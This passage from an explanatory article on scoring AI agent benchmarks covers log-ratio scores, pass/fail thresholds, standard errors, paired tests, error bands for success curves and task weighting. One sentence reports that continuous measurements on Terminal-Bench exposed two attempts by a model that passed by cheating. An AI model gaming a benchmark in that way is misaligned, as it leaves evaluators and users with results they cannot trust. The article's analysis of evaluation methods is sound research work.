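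Suppose an expert made a program four times as fast. The original program has a speedup of 1, so $J_{\text{base}} = 1$ and $J_{\text{ref}} = 4$. An agent that doubles the speed scores $\log 2 / \log 4 = 0.5$. One that makes the program sixteen times as fast scores $\log 16 / \log 4 = 2$, because it has made the expert's fourfold improvement twice over. A linear score would instead be $(J - 1)/3$:

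| Agent's speedup | Pass or fail | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 64 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| 256 | 1 | 85 | 3 |

Under the linear score, one task can determine the ranking. On ten tasks like this one, an agent that achieves a speedup of 256 on one task and no speedup on the other nine has an average of 8.5, while an agent that achieves a speedup of 16 on all ten has an average of 5. The clipped log-ratio reverses the ranking, with averages of 0.3 for the first agent and 2 for the second.

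This happens with real scores too. Raw scores on one ALE-Bench problem span four orders of magnitude. Two of the 40 tasks, the top 5%, supplied 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the log-ratio score. Even without a cap at the reference, linear scoring put the top ten of the earlier models in one group, and it did the same for the later models.

Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm from two requirements. First, the score should not depend on the unit, so it can use only the ratio $J/J_{\text{base}}$. Second, credit should add up when improvements are combined, so doubling the speed twice earns twice as much credit as doubling it once. Only multiples of the logarithm are continuous and meet both requirements. But the second requirement is a judgement about value. A user who pays for computing time by the second might reasonably care more about the first doubling, which saves half the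 original time, than about the second, which saves a quarter.

The limit of 3 is a convention. Scores are limited because the denominator becomes very small when the reference barely beats the baseline. On one task in *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark for speeding up real software, the expert sped up the program by a factor of only 1.001. An agent that doubled its speed would score about 693 without a limit. Dong and colleagues calculate that this task could account for a third of the total score. They would rather exclude such tasks, and treat a score that often hits the limit as a sign that the reference is too weak.

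The choice of baseline also matters. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), which uses tasks from data science competitions, sets the baseline at the score an agent could get by doing nothing. For a task about extracting phrases from tweets, doing nothing means submitting every tweet unchanged. A baseline of zero would have given agents credit for a result that takes no skill.

Percentiles don't require choosing a formula, because they show only how many other results a model beats. But like performance profiles, they depend on the comparison group. In the ALE-Bench data, adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of the pairs.

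### Where pass or fail works better

Giving credit for results above the reference did not help on every benchmark. Dong and colleagues re-scored four other benchmarks with continuous results. In AlgoTune, agents try to speed up numerical programs. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, supplied tasks that it normally scores as pass or fail. In *MLE-bench* (2024), agents enter past Kaggle data science competitions, and the main measure is the share of attempts that would have won a medal.

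The table gives the number of groups among the top ten. The figure in brackets is a saturation index, which is near 0 when the top five models are clearly separated and near 1 when their differences are within the noise.

| Benchmark | Attempts above the reference | Pass or fail | Capped at the reference | Credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 (1.00) | 1 (0.93) | 3 (0.03) |
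| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 (0.63) | 2 (0.88) | 3 (0.58) |
| SWE-fficiency (7 models) | 36.3% | 4 (0.10) | 5 (0.01) | 4 (0.02) |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 (0.10) | 3 (0.52) | 3 (0.73) |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 (0.51) | 3 (0.55) | not available |

To calculate the index for $n$ tasks, Dong and colleagues divide the first model's average lead over the fifth by the standard deviation of that lead across tasks, then multiply by $n^{1/4}$. The index is $e^{-g^2}$, where $g$ is the result. With 40 tasks, an average lead of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, $g$ is about 1.26 and the index is 0.21.

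On MLE-bench, medals separate the top models better than either continuous score. Competitions use very different metrics, and in some, a small change in the metric causes a large change in the scaled score. Suppose the median entry has an accuracy of 0.990 and the gold medal requires 0.995. On a linear scale where the median is 0 and the gold threshold is 1, an agent with an accuracy of 0.998 scores 1.6, so its last 0.003 of accuracy adds 0.6 points. A few results like this add noise to the average, while a medal counts the same however far the agent exceeds the threshold.

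Medals are not always the better choice, even on these competitions. *MLE-World* (2026) used 17 of the competitions to test methods for choosing which experiments an agent should run. Agents never won a gold medal on twelve of them, and on nine they won no medal at all. More than half of the golds came from one competition with a small leaderboard. *MLE-World* therefore ranks the methods by their average percentile among the human entries, which still differs between methods on the competitions without medals. But percentiles can also distort differences in score. On a task about normalizing English text, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th.

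On SWE-fficiency, giving partial credit for speeds below the expert's helped most, because the agents often fell short of the expert's speed. The benchmark's official score is also continuous, but it put all seven models in one group. That score is a harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal), so failed tasks affect it most. For example, four good results of 2 and one of 0.1 have a harmonic mean of only 0.42.

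The choice of mean can also change which agent ranks first. In Liu and colleagues' tests of scientific programs, Hy4-Preview had the highest geometric mean speedup, 2.13, but GPT-6 Astra saved the largest average share of running time and reached both speed targets most often. If every failed or slower program counts as a speedup of 1, the harmonic mean speedup is $1/(1 - \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average share of time saved, so it ranks agents in the same order as $\bar{R}$.

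### What lies behind a pass

Some benchmarks measure how good a result is and then discard the measurement. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent has to speed up a slow database query. The grader times the new query and compares the time with a limit, but records only whether the agent passed. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the benchmark's 89 tasks reduce a measured quantity to a pass or fail.

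In a re-run of 13 of these tasks with the measurements switched on, four models made three attempts at each task, for 156 attempts in all. Pass-or-fail scoring could not distinguish between Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task about optimizing an investment portfolio, all three passed every time, but Opus had a median speedup of 10.9 and the other two had 1.3. Across all the tasks, 69% of the passing attempts beat the reference solution.

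These measurements improved the overall ranking only slightly. They separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass or fail separated three. The evidence for the extra pair was weak, and the separation disappeared when Dong and colleagues looked only at passing attempts. A model can be far ahead on one task and behind on the next, so large differences on single tasks may not produce a clear overall winner. The measurements also revealed two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex that had passed by cheating, both of which had results that stood out from the rest.

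A pass rate also doesn't show how much an agent costs to run. Terminal-Bench 2.0 could not separate its top ten agents. Six of them recorded their token use, and the least economical used 7.3 times as many tokens in its median attempt as the most economical. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately. When they combined cost and quality into one score on ALE-Bench, the score ranked the models mostly by cost.

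Many tasks have no quantity to measure beyond success. Dong and colleagues found no tasks with such a quantity in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, 30 from an earlier version of OSWorld, and 20 from a customer-service benchmark. The samples are small, so up to 10–15% of the tasks in these benchmarks could still have one. If a bug fix either works or doesn't, there may be nothing above the reference to give credit for.

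*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that only 164 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified can distinguish any of the top agents from one another. These agents all solve the same 285 tasks and all fail the same 51. Better tests can help a little, because some accepted fixes are wrong. Dong and colleagues applied stricter tests from another research group, and these tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted fixes. With the corrected results, the leading group among the top 30 agents shrank from 23 to five, but the results could not separate any agent from its immediate neighbour in the ranking.

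## When does moving the threshold change the ranking, and is the change real?

When benchmark designers recompute results at several thresholds, small changes in the threshold usually leave the ranking almost unchanged, and larger ones mostly reorder models that were already close. Some success curves do cross, but on a benchmark with fewer than a hundred tasks, a lead of six or eight tasks can easily be luck. Most of the crossings in published tables therefore haven't been shown to be real.

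### EverydayBench at five cutoffs

*EverydayBench* has 77 everyday requests, such as planning a trip or comparing products on the live web. A language model gives each part of the agent's work 1 to 5 points, and the task score is the weighted average as a percentage of the maximum. An agent passes a task if it scores at least 85% overall and at least 3 points on every part. The researchers recomputed the pass rates of 19 configurations (combinations of model, agent software and effort setting) at five cutoffs, keeping the 3-point minimum:

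| Cutoff | Pass rate over all 1,463 attempts | Rank correlation with the 85% cutoff | Rank correlation with the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 0.974 | 0.916 |
| 80% | 44.1% | 0.979 | 0.909 |
| 85% | 31.7% | 1 | 0.902 |
| 90% | 18.4% | 0.942 | 0.823 |
| 95% | 7.4% | 0.868 | 0.753 |

Raising the cutoff from 75% to 95% cuts the pass rate to a seventh but changes the ranking much less. No configuration beats the better of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 at any of the five cutoffs. The 3-point minimum has little effect, since dropping it would let only five more attempts pass at 85%.

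These correlations are high partly because the configurations differ so much in ability. At the 85% cutoff, their pass rates range from 9% to 55%, and no reasonable cutoff would bring the weakest one near the top. The correlation can therefore be 0.97 even if many configurations swap places with their neighbours in the ranking.

The weaker agreement at 95% doesn't show that the models' true order is different there. From 85% to 95%, the standard deviation of the 19 configurations' pass rates falls from 14.9 percentage points to 4.4, while the standard error of a typical pass rate falls only from 5.3 points to 3.0. Because the differences between configurations shrink faster than the noise, the ranking would become less stable even if the true order stayed the same. At 95%, the best configuration passes 12 tasks, several others pass eight or nine, and two pass none.

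One configuration accounts for about two thirds of the disagreement between the average score and the pass rate at 85%. GPT-6 Sol in the agent program Qwen Code is seventeenth by average but eighth by pass rate. *EverydayBench* explains this only by noting that a pass rewards complete outcomes, but the other results suggest a more specific cause. At all five cutoffs, this configuration passes at least as many tasks as Claude Haiku 5.5, which is thirteenth by average. Since the average is the area under the success curve, GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code must pass fewer tasks than Claude Haiku 5.5 at some cutoffs below 75%.

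The most likely reason is invalid output. An answer in the wrong format scores 0, whereas even the worst valid answer gets 1 point out of 5 on every part, or 20%. Haiku had nine invalid outputs in 77 attempts. If those nine would otherwise have averaged 70%, they lowered its average score by about 8 points. If they would have passed as often as its other attempts, they lowered its pass rate by only about 3 points. GPT-6 Sol in Qwen Code must have had even more zeros, or many other low scores. *EverydayBench* doesn't report how many invalid outputs GPT-6 Sol had there, so this explanation is a guess. Whether it is right matters a lot to anyone who could detect an invalid file and run the task again.

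### Stable rankings in other benchmarks

In Claw-Eval, Ye and colleagues gave 14 models three attempts at each task and counted a task only if all three attempts reached 0.75. They then moved the threshold and compared each new ranking with the original:

| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall correlation | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

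Kendall's correlation depends on how many pairs of models change order between two rankings. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so if there are no ties, a correlation of 0.93 means that about three pairs changed order, and 0.74 means that about twelve did.

Ye and colleagues also changed the weights in the task score, which changed the ranking by passes more than the ranking by averages. By default, completing the task counts for 0.8 and recovering from injected errors counts for 0.2. With equal weights, the Kendall correlation with the default ranking was 0.93 for averages but 0.78 for passes. This happened because the threshold stayed at 0.75 while the new weights made that score easier to reach. Ye and colleagues injected no errors in the main tests, so every attempt got full marks for recovery. An attempt with no safety violation then needed a completion score of 0.69 to pass under the default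 weights (0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 ≈ 0.75), but only 0.50 under equal weights. Changing the weights without converting the threshold therefore also changes the completion score needed to pass.

A ranking is most robust to moving the threshold when few scores lie near it. *STARGAZER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on finding planets from measurements of how stars wobble. For each matched planet, the grader calculates a distance $d$ between the submitted orbit and the true one and converts it to $e^{-d}$, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a poor one. The match score is the average of these values, minus 0.25 for each missing or extra planet. To pass, an agent must find the right number of planets, fit the measurements well, and get a match score of at least 0.8, which means a typical distance of about 0.22 or less.

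The match scores form two peaks, and only 14% of them lie between 0.72 and 0.88. Moving the threshold by 10% in either direction changed the models' pass rates by at most 5 percentage points and did not reverse the order of any two models. Liu and colleagues report the same ranking at every threshold from 0.5 to 1. The result at the top of that range is weak evidence, because only an exact recovery of the orbit scores 1. Over the rest of the range, a stable ranking is expected when results are nearly pass-or-fail, because the success curve is almost flat and moving the threshold has little effect.

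*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) plots success at every threshold instead of choosing one. It tested eight models on checking data, verifying analyses and proposing hypotheses in eight fields of the life sciences. The curve shows the share of fields in which a model's average exceeds the threshold on all three kinds of work. This depends only on the model's lowest average in each field, so the area under the curve equals the mean of those lowest averages, which ranged from 30.6 to 70.1 out of 100 across the models. The models' overall scores were higher, from 39.8 to 78.1, because they combine all three kinds of work. GLM-5.3 had an overall score of 70.5 but averaged only 3.5 at verifying analyses of gene-editing screens, so its curve cannot exceed seven fields out of eight at any threshold above 3.5.

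Huang and colleagues warn that no point on this curve is a validated pass mark for scientific work. They also tested the three kinds of work on separate tasks, so passing the threshold on all three does not show that a model can carry one project from raw data to a sound hypothesis. The same caution applies to most thresholds on agent benchmarks. The 85% in EverydayBench and the 0.75 in Claw-Eval are sensible choices, but a stable ranking around them does not show that work scoring above them is good enough to use.

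### Two models that change places

The largest reversal among the 19 configurations in EverydayBench is between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, both running in OpenAI's Codex at high effort. No other pair trades leads of six or more tasks. The number of tasks that each passes, out of 77, is:

| Cutoff | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 48 | 48 | tie |
| 80% | 39 | 45 | GPT-6 Sol by 6 |
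| 85% | 33 | 30 | GPT-5.6 Sol by 3 |
| 90% | 23 | 15 | GPT-5.6 Sol by 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 |

GPT-6 Sol appears to produce more work that is fairly good, while GPT-5.6 Sol appears to produce more that is excellent. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks fourth by average score and GPT-6 Sol ranks sixth, but the averages don't show that their success curves cross.

To judge whether the crossing is real, we need the standard error of a pass rate. With one attempt at each of $N$ tasks, and a pass rate of $p$, it is

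$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For two independent pass rates, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. At the 80% cutoff, GPT-6 Sol leads by 7.8 percentage points with a standard error of 8.0, or 0.97 standard errors. At 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 10.4 points with a standard error of 6.9, or 1.51 standard errors. A crossing requires both leads to be real, and neither meets the usual rule of thumb of about two standard errors.

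Comparing the same model at two effort levels also gives a sense of the noise. At the 75% cutoff, GPT-6 Sol passes 55 tasks at medium effort and 48 at high effort. At 85%, the order reverses, with 22 passes at medium effort and 30 at high. Extra effort may turn decent answers into either very good or bad ones, but this evidence is too weak to justify believing that.

The evidence that the two models' scores are distributed differently is somewhat better. GPT-6 Sol has 30 tasks that pass at 80% but not at 90%, and GPT-5.6 Sol has 16, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. This doesn't prove that the curves cross, because one model could be ahead at every threshold by a varying margin. We also chose this pair by searching the whole table for the largest reversal. The 19 configurations form 171 pairs, and if all the configurations were equally good, about two pairs would differ this much in this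 band by chance.

### What a paired test would need

Both models attempted the same 77 tasks, and the calculation above ignores this. Hard tasks pull down both models' pass rates, so part of the noise cancels in the gap. A paired test makes use of the cancellation by looking only at the tasks that one model passes and the other fails. If $b$ tasks go one way and $c$ the other, the lead in standard errors is

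$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

At the 90% cutoff, the totals give a numerator of 8, but the denominator depends on how many tasks both models pass. If they share 11 of GPT-6 Sol's 15 passes, then $b$ is 12, $c$ is 4 and the lead is two standard errors. If they share only five, $b + c$ is 28 and the lead is 1.5 standard errors, hardly better than before. Under an exact binomial test, which suits such small numbers better, the lead would be significant only if they shared at least 13 of the 15.

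At the 80% cutoff, GPT-6 Sol's lead of six tasks would reach two standard errors only if GPT-6 Sol passed at least 38 of the 39 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol passed. The exact test would require all 39. That much overlap would be remarkable for two agents doing open-ended web research. So a paired test probably would not confirm GPT-6 Sol's lead at lower cutoffs, though it might confirm GPT-5.6 Sol's lead at the top of the scale. The test requires each model's score on each task, but EverydayBench's table contains only totals.

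The same arithmetic applies to smaller benchmarks. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Grok 4.5 passes 13 of 46 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passes seven. Even that difference is 1.5 standard errors if we treat the results as independent.

### An error band for the whole curve

A standard error at one threshold describes one point on the curve. Someone who reads the whole curve is making many comparisons at once, and with enough of them one is likely to look significant by chance. A classical inequality due to Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz gives a band that covers every threshold together. If a benchmark's $N$ tasks are a random sample from a larger population, then with at least 95% probability the true curve stays within

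$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2N}} \approx \frac{1.36}{\sqrt{N}}$$

of the measured curve everywhere. The inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. It gives these widths:

| Independent units | Band for the whole curve | 95% interval at one threshold, pass rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the areas in DISCERN) | ±0.48 | too few for the formula |
| 46 (Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench) | ±0.20 | ±0.14 |
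| 77 (EverydayBench) | ±0.155 | ±0.11 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | ±0.031 |

In the middle of the range, the band is about 40% wider than the interval at a single threshold. It is wider than necessary near the ends of the curve, where pass rates are close to 0 or 1. DISCERN's curve is based on only eight areas, so it describes those eight but is nearly useless as an estimate for the rest of biology.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a better way to compare two models than checking whether their bands overlap, which is too strict. The test uses the largest gap between the two curves at any threshold. With 77 independent scores for each model, that gap has to reach about 0.22, or 17 tasks, to be significant at the 5% level. The largest gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in the published table is eight tasks. When task-by-task scores are available, a permutation test like the one on ALE-Bench can also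 test the gap while keeping each task's two scores paired. The evaluator compares the largest gap between the real curves with the largest gaps between a few thousand pairs of shuffled curves.

### When attempts repeat

Many benchmarks run each task several times, and counting every attempt as a separate piece of evidence can make the standard error much too small. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulates 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. Grouping the attempts by task gave a standard error of 7.3 points, while pooling all 400 attempts gave 2.5 points. The pass rate was 48.25% in both cases.

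The variance of a pass rate has two parts. With $M$ tasks and $N$ attempts at each,

$$\text{Var} = \frac{v}{M} + \frac{q}{MN}$$

Here $v$ measures how much the true chance of success differs from task to task, and $q$ is the average variance of a single attempt at a given task. More attempts per task shrink only the contribution of $q$. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the simulation, $v$ is 1/12 and $q$ is 1/6. With 20 tasks, the expected standard error is then 11.2 points for one attempt per task and 6.8 points for 20 attempts, and it would still be 6.5 points with infinitely many.

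Only the second part matters when measuring how a model does on these particular 20 tasks, and more attempts can make it as small as desired. Both parts matter when predicting how the model will do on other tasks of the same kind. Milletarì and Kundu add that the formula assumes the tasks are a random sample of such work, and that running more attempts will not correct a poor selection of tasks.

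*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of 70 spreadsheet tasks with up to five attempts each, puts an upper limit on the standard error from the choice of tasks without separating the two parts. Each task's pass rate must lie between 0 and 1, so this standard error is at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)/70}$, where $p$ is the average pass rate. At an average of 50%, the limit is 6 points. The standard error reaches this limit only if the model passes some tasks every time and fails the others every time.

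The bootstrap is the most practical way to measure uncertainty in a whole success curve. The evaluator draws tasks at random with replacement, includes all the attempts at each drawn task, and recalculates the curve. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the curve would vary with a different set of tasks. To compare two models, the evaluator uses the same draws for both. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in which agents use online tools, applied the method at a single threshold with 10,000 resamples. For a pass rate of 78.2%, the interval was ±2.5 points, about what the simple binomial formula gives for 1,000 tasks.

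Resampling cannot reveal an error that all tasks share. *MCP-Atlas* advises readers to allow for differences of 2 to 5 points depending on which model judges the answers, which can be larger than the sampling error. EverydayBench checks claims against live web pages, and when its researchers judged the same answers again after 20 days, the average score had fallen from 69.0% to 63.0%. If every score fell by 5 points, the pass rate would fall as much as if the cutoff rose from 85% to 90%, which lowers it from 31.7% to 18.4%. When many scores lie near the threshold, a modest drift in the scores can change the pass rate substantially.

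### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Suppose two equally good models attempt 77 tasks. At a threshold fixed in advance, where about half the tasks pass, chance alone will separate the models by about five tasks on average. If a reader looks at both curves and picks the threshold where they are furthest apart, the average gap is about ten. Both figures treat the two sets of scores as independent, and pairing the scores by task would reduce them. Choosing the threshold after seeing the results roughly doubles the apparent difference, and an ordinary significance test at that threshold would not correct for this.

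A company has an obvious incentive to choose the threshold that makes its model look best, but the same thing can happen innocently when a designer tries several thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the models. On ALE-Bench, Dong and colleagues chose a threshold because it separated the earlier models, but it did not separate the later ones. Their saturation index, on which 1 means that the differences among the top five models are within the noise, rose from 0.41 to 0.85. Part of that rise occurred because the later models were too capable for the threshold to separate them, so it isn't a clean measurement of the selection effect.

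A designer can choose the threshold fairly by basing it on the meaning of the task before any model has run. If the threshold has to come from data, the designer can use half of the tasks to choose it and the other half to compare the models. The permutation test described above also works, because it searches for the largest gap in the shuffled data just as the reader did in the real data. Publishing the full curve lets readers check whether the chosen threshold favors a particular model.

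### What a cutoff costs

Turning a graded score into a pass or a fail discards information. How much depends on the distribution of the scores. Suppose the scores of two models follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and one model's mean is higher by a small amount $\delta$. With $N$ tasks each, the difference between the averages is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2/N}}$$

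standard errors. With a threshold at the median, each model passes about half its tasks. The height of the normal curve at its centre is about $0.4/\sigma$, so the pass rates differ by about $0.4\,\delta/\sigma$, and the standard error of this difference is $0.5\sqrt{2/N}$. The ratio is 0.8 times the figure for the averages. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of tasks, the efficiency is the square of that ratio:

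$$\left(\frac{1/\sqrt{2\pi}}{1/2}\right)^2 = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64$$

A pass rate from 100 tasks is then about as informative as an average from 64. The median is the best place for a single cutoff, and the loss grows quickly as the threshold moves away from it:

| Pass rate at the threshold | Efficiency compared with the average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 32% | 59% |
| 16% | 44% |
| 7% | 27% |
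| 2% | 13% |

If EverydayBench's scores were roughly normal, its 85% cutoff would keep a little under 60% of the information and its 95% cutoff less than 30%. Using three levels instead, with the bottom 27% of scores worth 0, the middle 46% worth 0.5 and the top 27% worth 1, would keep 81%.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the better model's scores are higher throughout the distribution. When scores cluster near 0 and 1, a cutoff between the clusters loses almost no efficiency relative to the average score, and can even gain some. Suppose attempts score around 0.95 when they succeed and around 0.05 when they fail, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each figure, and two models differ only in how often they succeed. The scatter around each figure is then noise that affects the average but not the pass rate, so at a success rate of about 50% the pass rate is 5% more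 efficient. If the models also differ in the quality of their successes, the pass rate doesn't measure that difference.

Real scores lie between these cases. Dong and colleagues split ALE-Bench's 40 contests into random halves and checked how well the rankings from the two halves agreed. For the 95 later models, the agreement was 0.83 with their graded score, 0.81 when a run had only to beat the median human, and 0.66 when it had to match the contest winner. The drop from 0.83 to 0.81 is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero. So when models differ widely in ability, a well-placed threshold makes the ranking slightly less reliable, and a very high one makes it much less reliable. The loss was larger among the ten best models.

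### When the curve adds something to the average

A success curve changes the conclusion about two models only if their curves cross, since a model that is ahead at every threshold also has the higher average. The scores also have to be spread out. On a benchmark like Stargazer, where most scores fall in two clusters, the curve is nearly flat between them, so one pass rate summarizes it well. Finally, each model's lead has to exceed the error on the side of the crossing where it is ahead.

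Composite-Bench comes closer to meeting these conditions than EverydayBench does. On Composite-Bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash leads Grok 4.5 in solved tasks by 3.4 standard errors even without pairing, although Grok has the slightly higher average. If the two models' true averages are equal, Grok must be ahead at some threshold below full marks, but without intervals for the averages we can't be sure it is.

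Testing on more tasks would settle whether the change in ranking between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol is real. If the true gaps match those in the table, an unpaired comparison would need about 325 tasks for the lead at the 80% cutoff to reach two standard errors, and about 640 for an 80% chance of detecting it. Pairing would reduce these numbers, perhaps by half if the models tend to fail on the same tasks. The paired test that Dong and colleagues used on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points. Both leads in the EverydayBench table are larger than that, but the largest gap between neighbours in SWE-bench Verified's top ten is only 1.4 points.

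## Does the same score mean the same thing on every task?

Testing on more tasks reduces the noise in a comparison, but it does not make 0.8 on one task equivalent to 0.8 on another. The average score depends most on scores being comparable, because it counts a rise of 0.1 the same on every task and anywhere on the scale. Using a threshold of 0.8 for every task requires a weaker assumption, that 0.8 represents the same standard on each. The full-pass rate assumes only that full marks mean the task is finished.

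A designer's choice of weights can break both of the stronger assumptions. Take the invoice task with ten checks again, and suppose two agents get identical results on eight of the checks, worth 7.8 points. Agent H also gets the total right but never sends the summary email. Agent J sends the email but gets the total wrong. Their scores depend on how much the last two checks weigh:

| Weight of the correct total | Weight of the email | Agent H | Agent J |
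|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Suppose both agents score 0.85 on a second task. With the weights in the top row, H leads by 0.88 to 0.79 on the average score and by 100% to 50% on the pass rate at 0.8. With the weights in the bottom row, J leads by the same margins. The full-pass rate does not change, because neither agent gets full marks on the invoices under any weights. On many tasks the right weights are much less obvious than they are here, where most people would call the bottom row unreasonable.

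In the robot benchmark Mind2Act World, each task has its own rules for partial credit. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the scores as comparable between systems on the same task. The leaderboard still averages scores across 30 tasks, and its weights can push a system's overall score below its success rate, even though every success scores 100. GPT-6 Astra has an overall task score of 30.2 out of 100 but an overall success rate of 34.6%. Half of the overall score comes from the ten hardest tasks, which combine reasoning with precise movement, while the success rate counts all attempts equally. With equal weights, Astra's task score would be 35.9.

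### Good steps and wrong conclusions

Partial credit can also measure something different from success. *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 21 tasks that required drawing a biological conclusion from measurements of single cells. An agent passed only if its final answer exactly matched the correct one, which used a fixed vocabulary. Separately, four language models marked the agent's working against a rubric of the steps the analysis had to get right.

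Of 1,068 attempts, 1,066 earned some credit on the rubric, but only 125 (11.7%) reached the right conclusion. The passing attempts averaged 75.9% on the rubric and the failing ones 58.7%, so the average over all attempts was about 61%. Reading that average as a success rate would greatly overstate how often attempts reached the right conclusion.

The rubric score partly predicts whether an attempt passes. A randomly chosen passing attempt had a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing one 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an uninformative rubric. But only 47 of the about 106 attempts in the top tenth by rubric score passed, and more than half of all passing attempts scored below that group, so no threshold on the rubric score would reproduce the official results.

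The markers agreed fairly well on the quality of the working, with an average correlation of 0.90 between their scores, so disagreement between them is not the main reason for the pattern. Differences between tasks may explain part of it, since pass rates ranged from zero on five tasks to 51% on the easiest. If some rubrics are more generous than others, pooling all the attempts could make the link look stronger or weaker than it is within a single task.

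One of the tasks shows how an agent can do much of the analysis well and still fail. Human and monkey cells in the same embryo exchange chemical signals, and the agent had to decide whether one family of signals dominated. None did. Agents often named the family with the largest raw count, and only two of 50 attempts passed. A biologist who plans to check the analysis might still save time with such an attempt, while one who relies on the conclusion would be misled. (The pass mark isn't perfect either. Diks and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching penalizes valid conclusions they did not anticipate.)

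### Thresholds that move in jumps

A common threshold is less common than it looks when tasks have different numbers of checks. If a task has $K$ equally weighted yes-or-no checks, a threshold of $\tau$ lets the agent fail at most $(1-\tau)K$ of them, rounded down:

| Number of checks | Failures allowed at 0.75 | At 0.80 | At 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
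| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A threshold of 0.80 therefore demands perfection on a task with four checks and tolerates a mistake on a task with five.

*JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 30 problems in which agents build web applications. Each problem has several tasks, and the designers marked the essential ones as core. An application passes a core task if it meets all of the task's mandatory criteria and at least 80% of the task's criteria overall. The whole application succeeds only if it runs and passes every core task.

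The tasks in JoyFrontBench have only about 3.4 criteria each. At a threshold of 0.80, 86.6% of the core tasks require every criterion to be met. At 0.90, 99.1% do, so that threshold is almost a full-pass rule for core tasks. The average success rate of five models fell from 58.2% at a threshold of 0.75 to 50.9% at 0.80 and 44.9% at 0.90. The last increase lowered the rate by six points, even though it made the rule stricter for only an eighth of the core tasks, because a single failed core task makes the whole application fail.

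Two of the failed applications had almost the same average score, but few users would consider their failures equally serious. A personal-finance dashboard scored 90.5%. When the user entered a transfer of −5 dollars, it silently dropped the minus sign and asked the user to confirm a transfer of 5 dollars. It also failed to update the budget after a valid transfer. An animation of an octopus playing the drums scored 87.5% and met every mandatory criterion. It failed because the octopus's arms did not taper and the drums did not move when struck. Both applications would pass if the threshold were an average of 85%, but both fail under the official rule.

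Almost a third of the unsuccessful applications with valid judgements scored at least 90% on average. On the 70 problems in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score (90.5%) but came third on application success (55.7%), behind Qwen3.8 Max (57.6%) and Kimi K3 (56.7%). This change in ranking is weak evidence of a real difference, because each success rate comes from 210 attempts and has a standard error of at least three points.

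### Four measures of the same work

Designers who group checks into stages have more choices to make. In KNOWS, the benchmark that *The Hard Part Comes After Search* introduced, each of the 110 tasks ends in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides and has four to nine checkpoints. The paper reports four measures, which it orders from strictest to loosest:

| Measure | Comet | GPT-5.5, text only | Claude Opus 4.7, with screenshots |
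|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every step correct | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Checkpoints with every step correct | 35.4% | 20.6% | 16.7% |
| Average fraction of each checkpoint | 70.0% | 41.9% | 42.5% |
| Fraction of all steps | 64.7% | 38.0% | 39.1% |

Comet, a commercial AI browser running Opus 4.7 in this test, could therefore have a success rate of 3% or 70% on the same work, depending on the measure. The order of the other two agents also depends on the measure, though the 0.6-point gap on the third measure is too small to mean much.

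The supposedly loosest measure gives all three agents a lower score than the one before it. The last two measures differ only in how they weight the checkpoints. Counting all steps gives large checkpoints more weight, while averaging over checkpoints gives them all the same weight. If checkpoint $j$ has $n_j$ steps and the agent gets a fraction $f_j$ of them right, then for one task

$$\text{fraction of all steps} = \text{average of } f_j + \frac{\text{Cov}(n_j, f_j)}{\text{average of } n_j}$$

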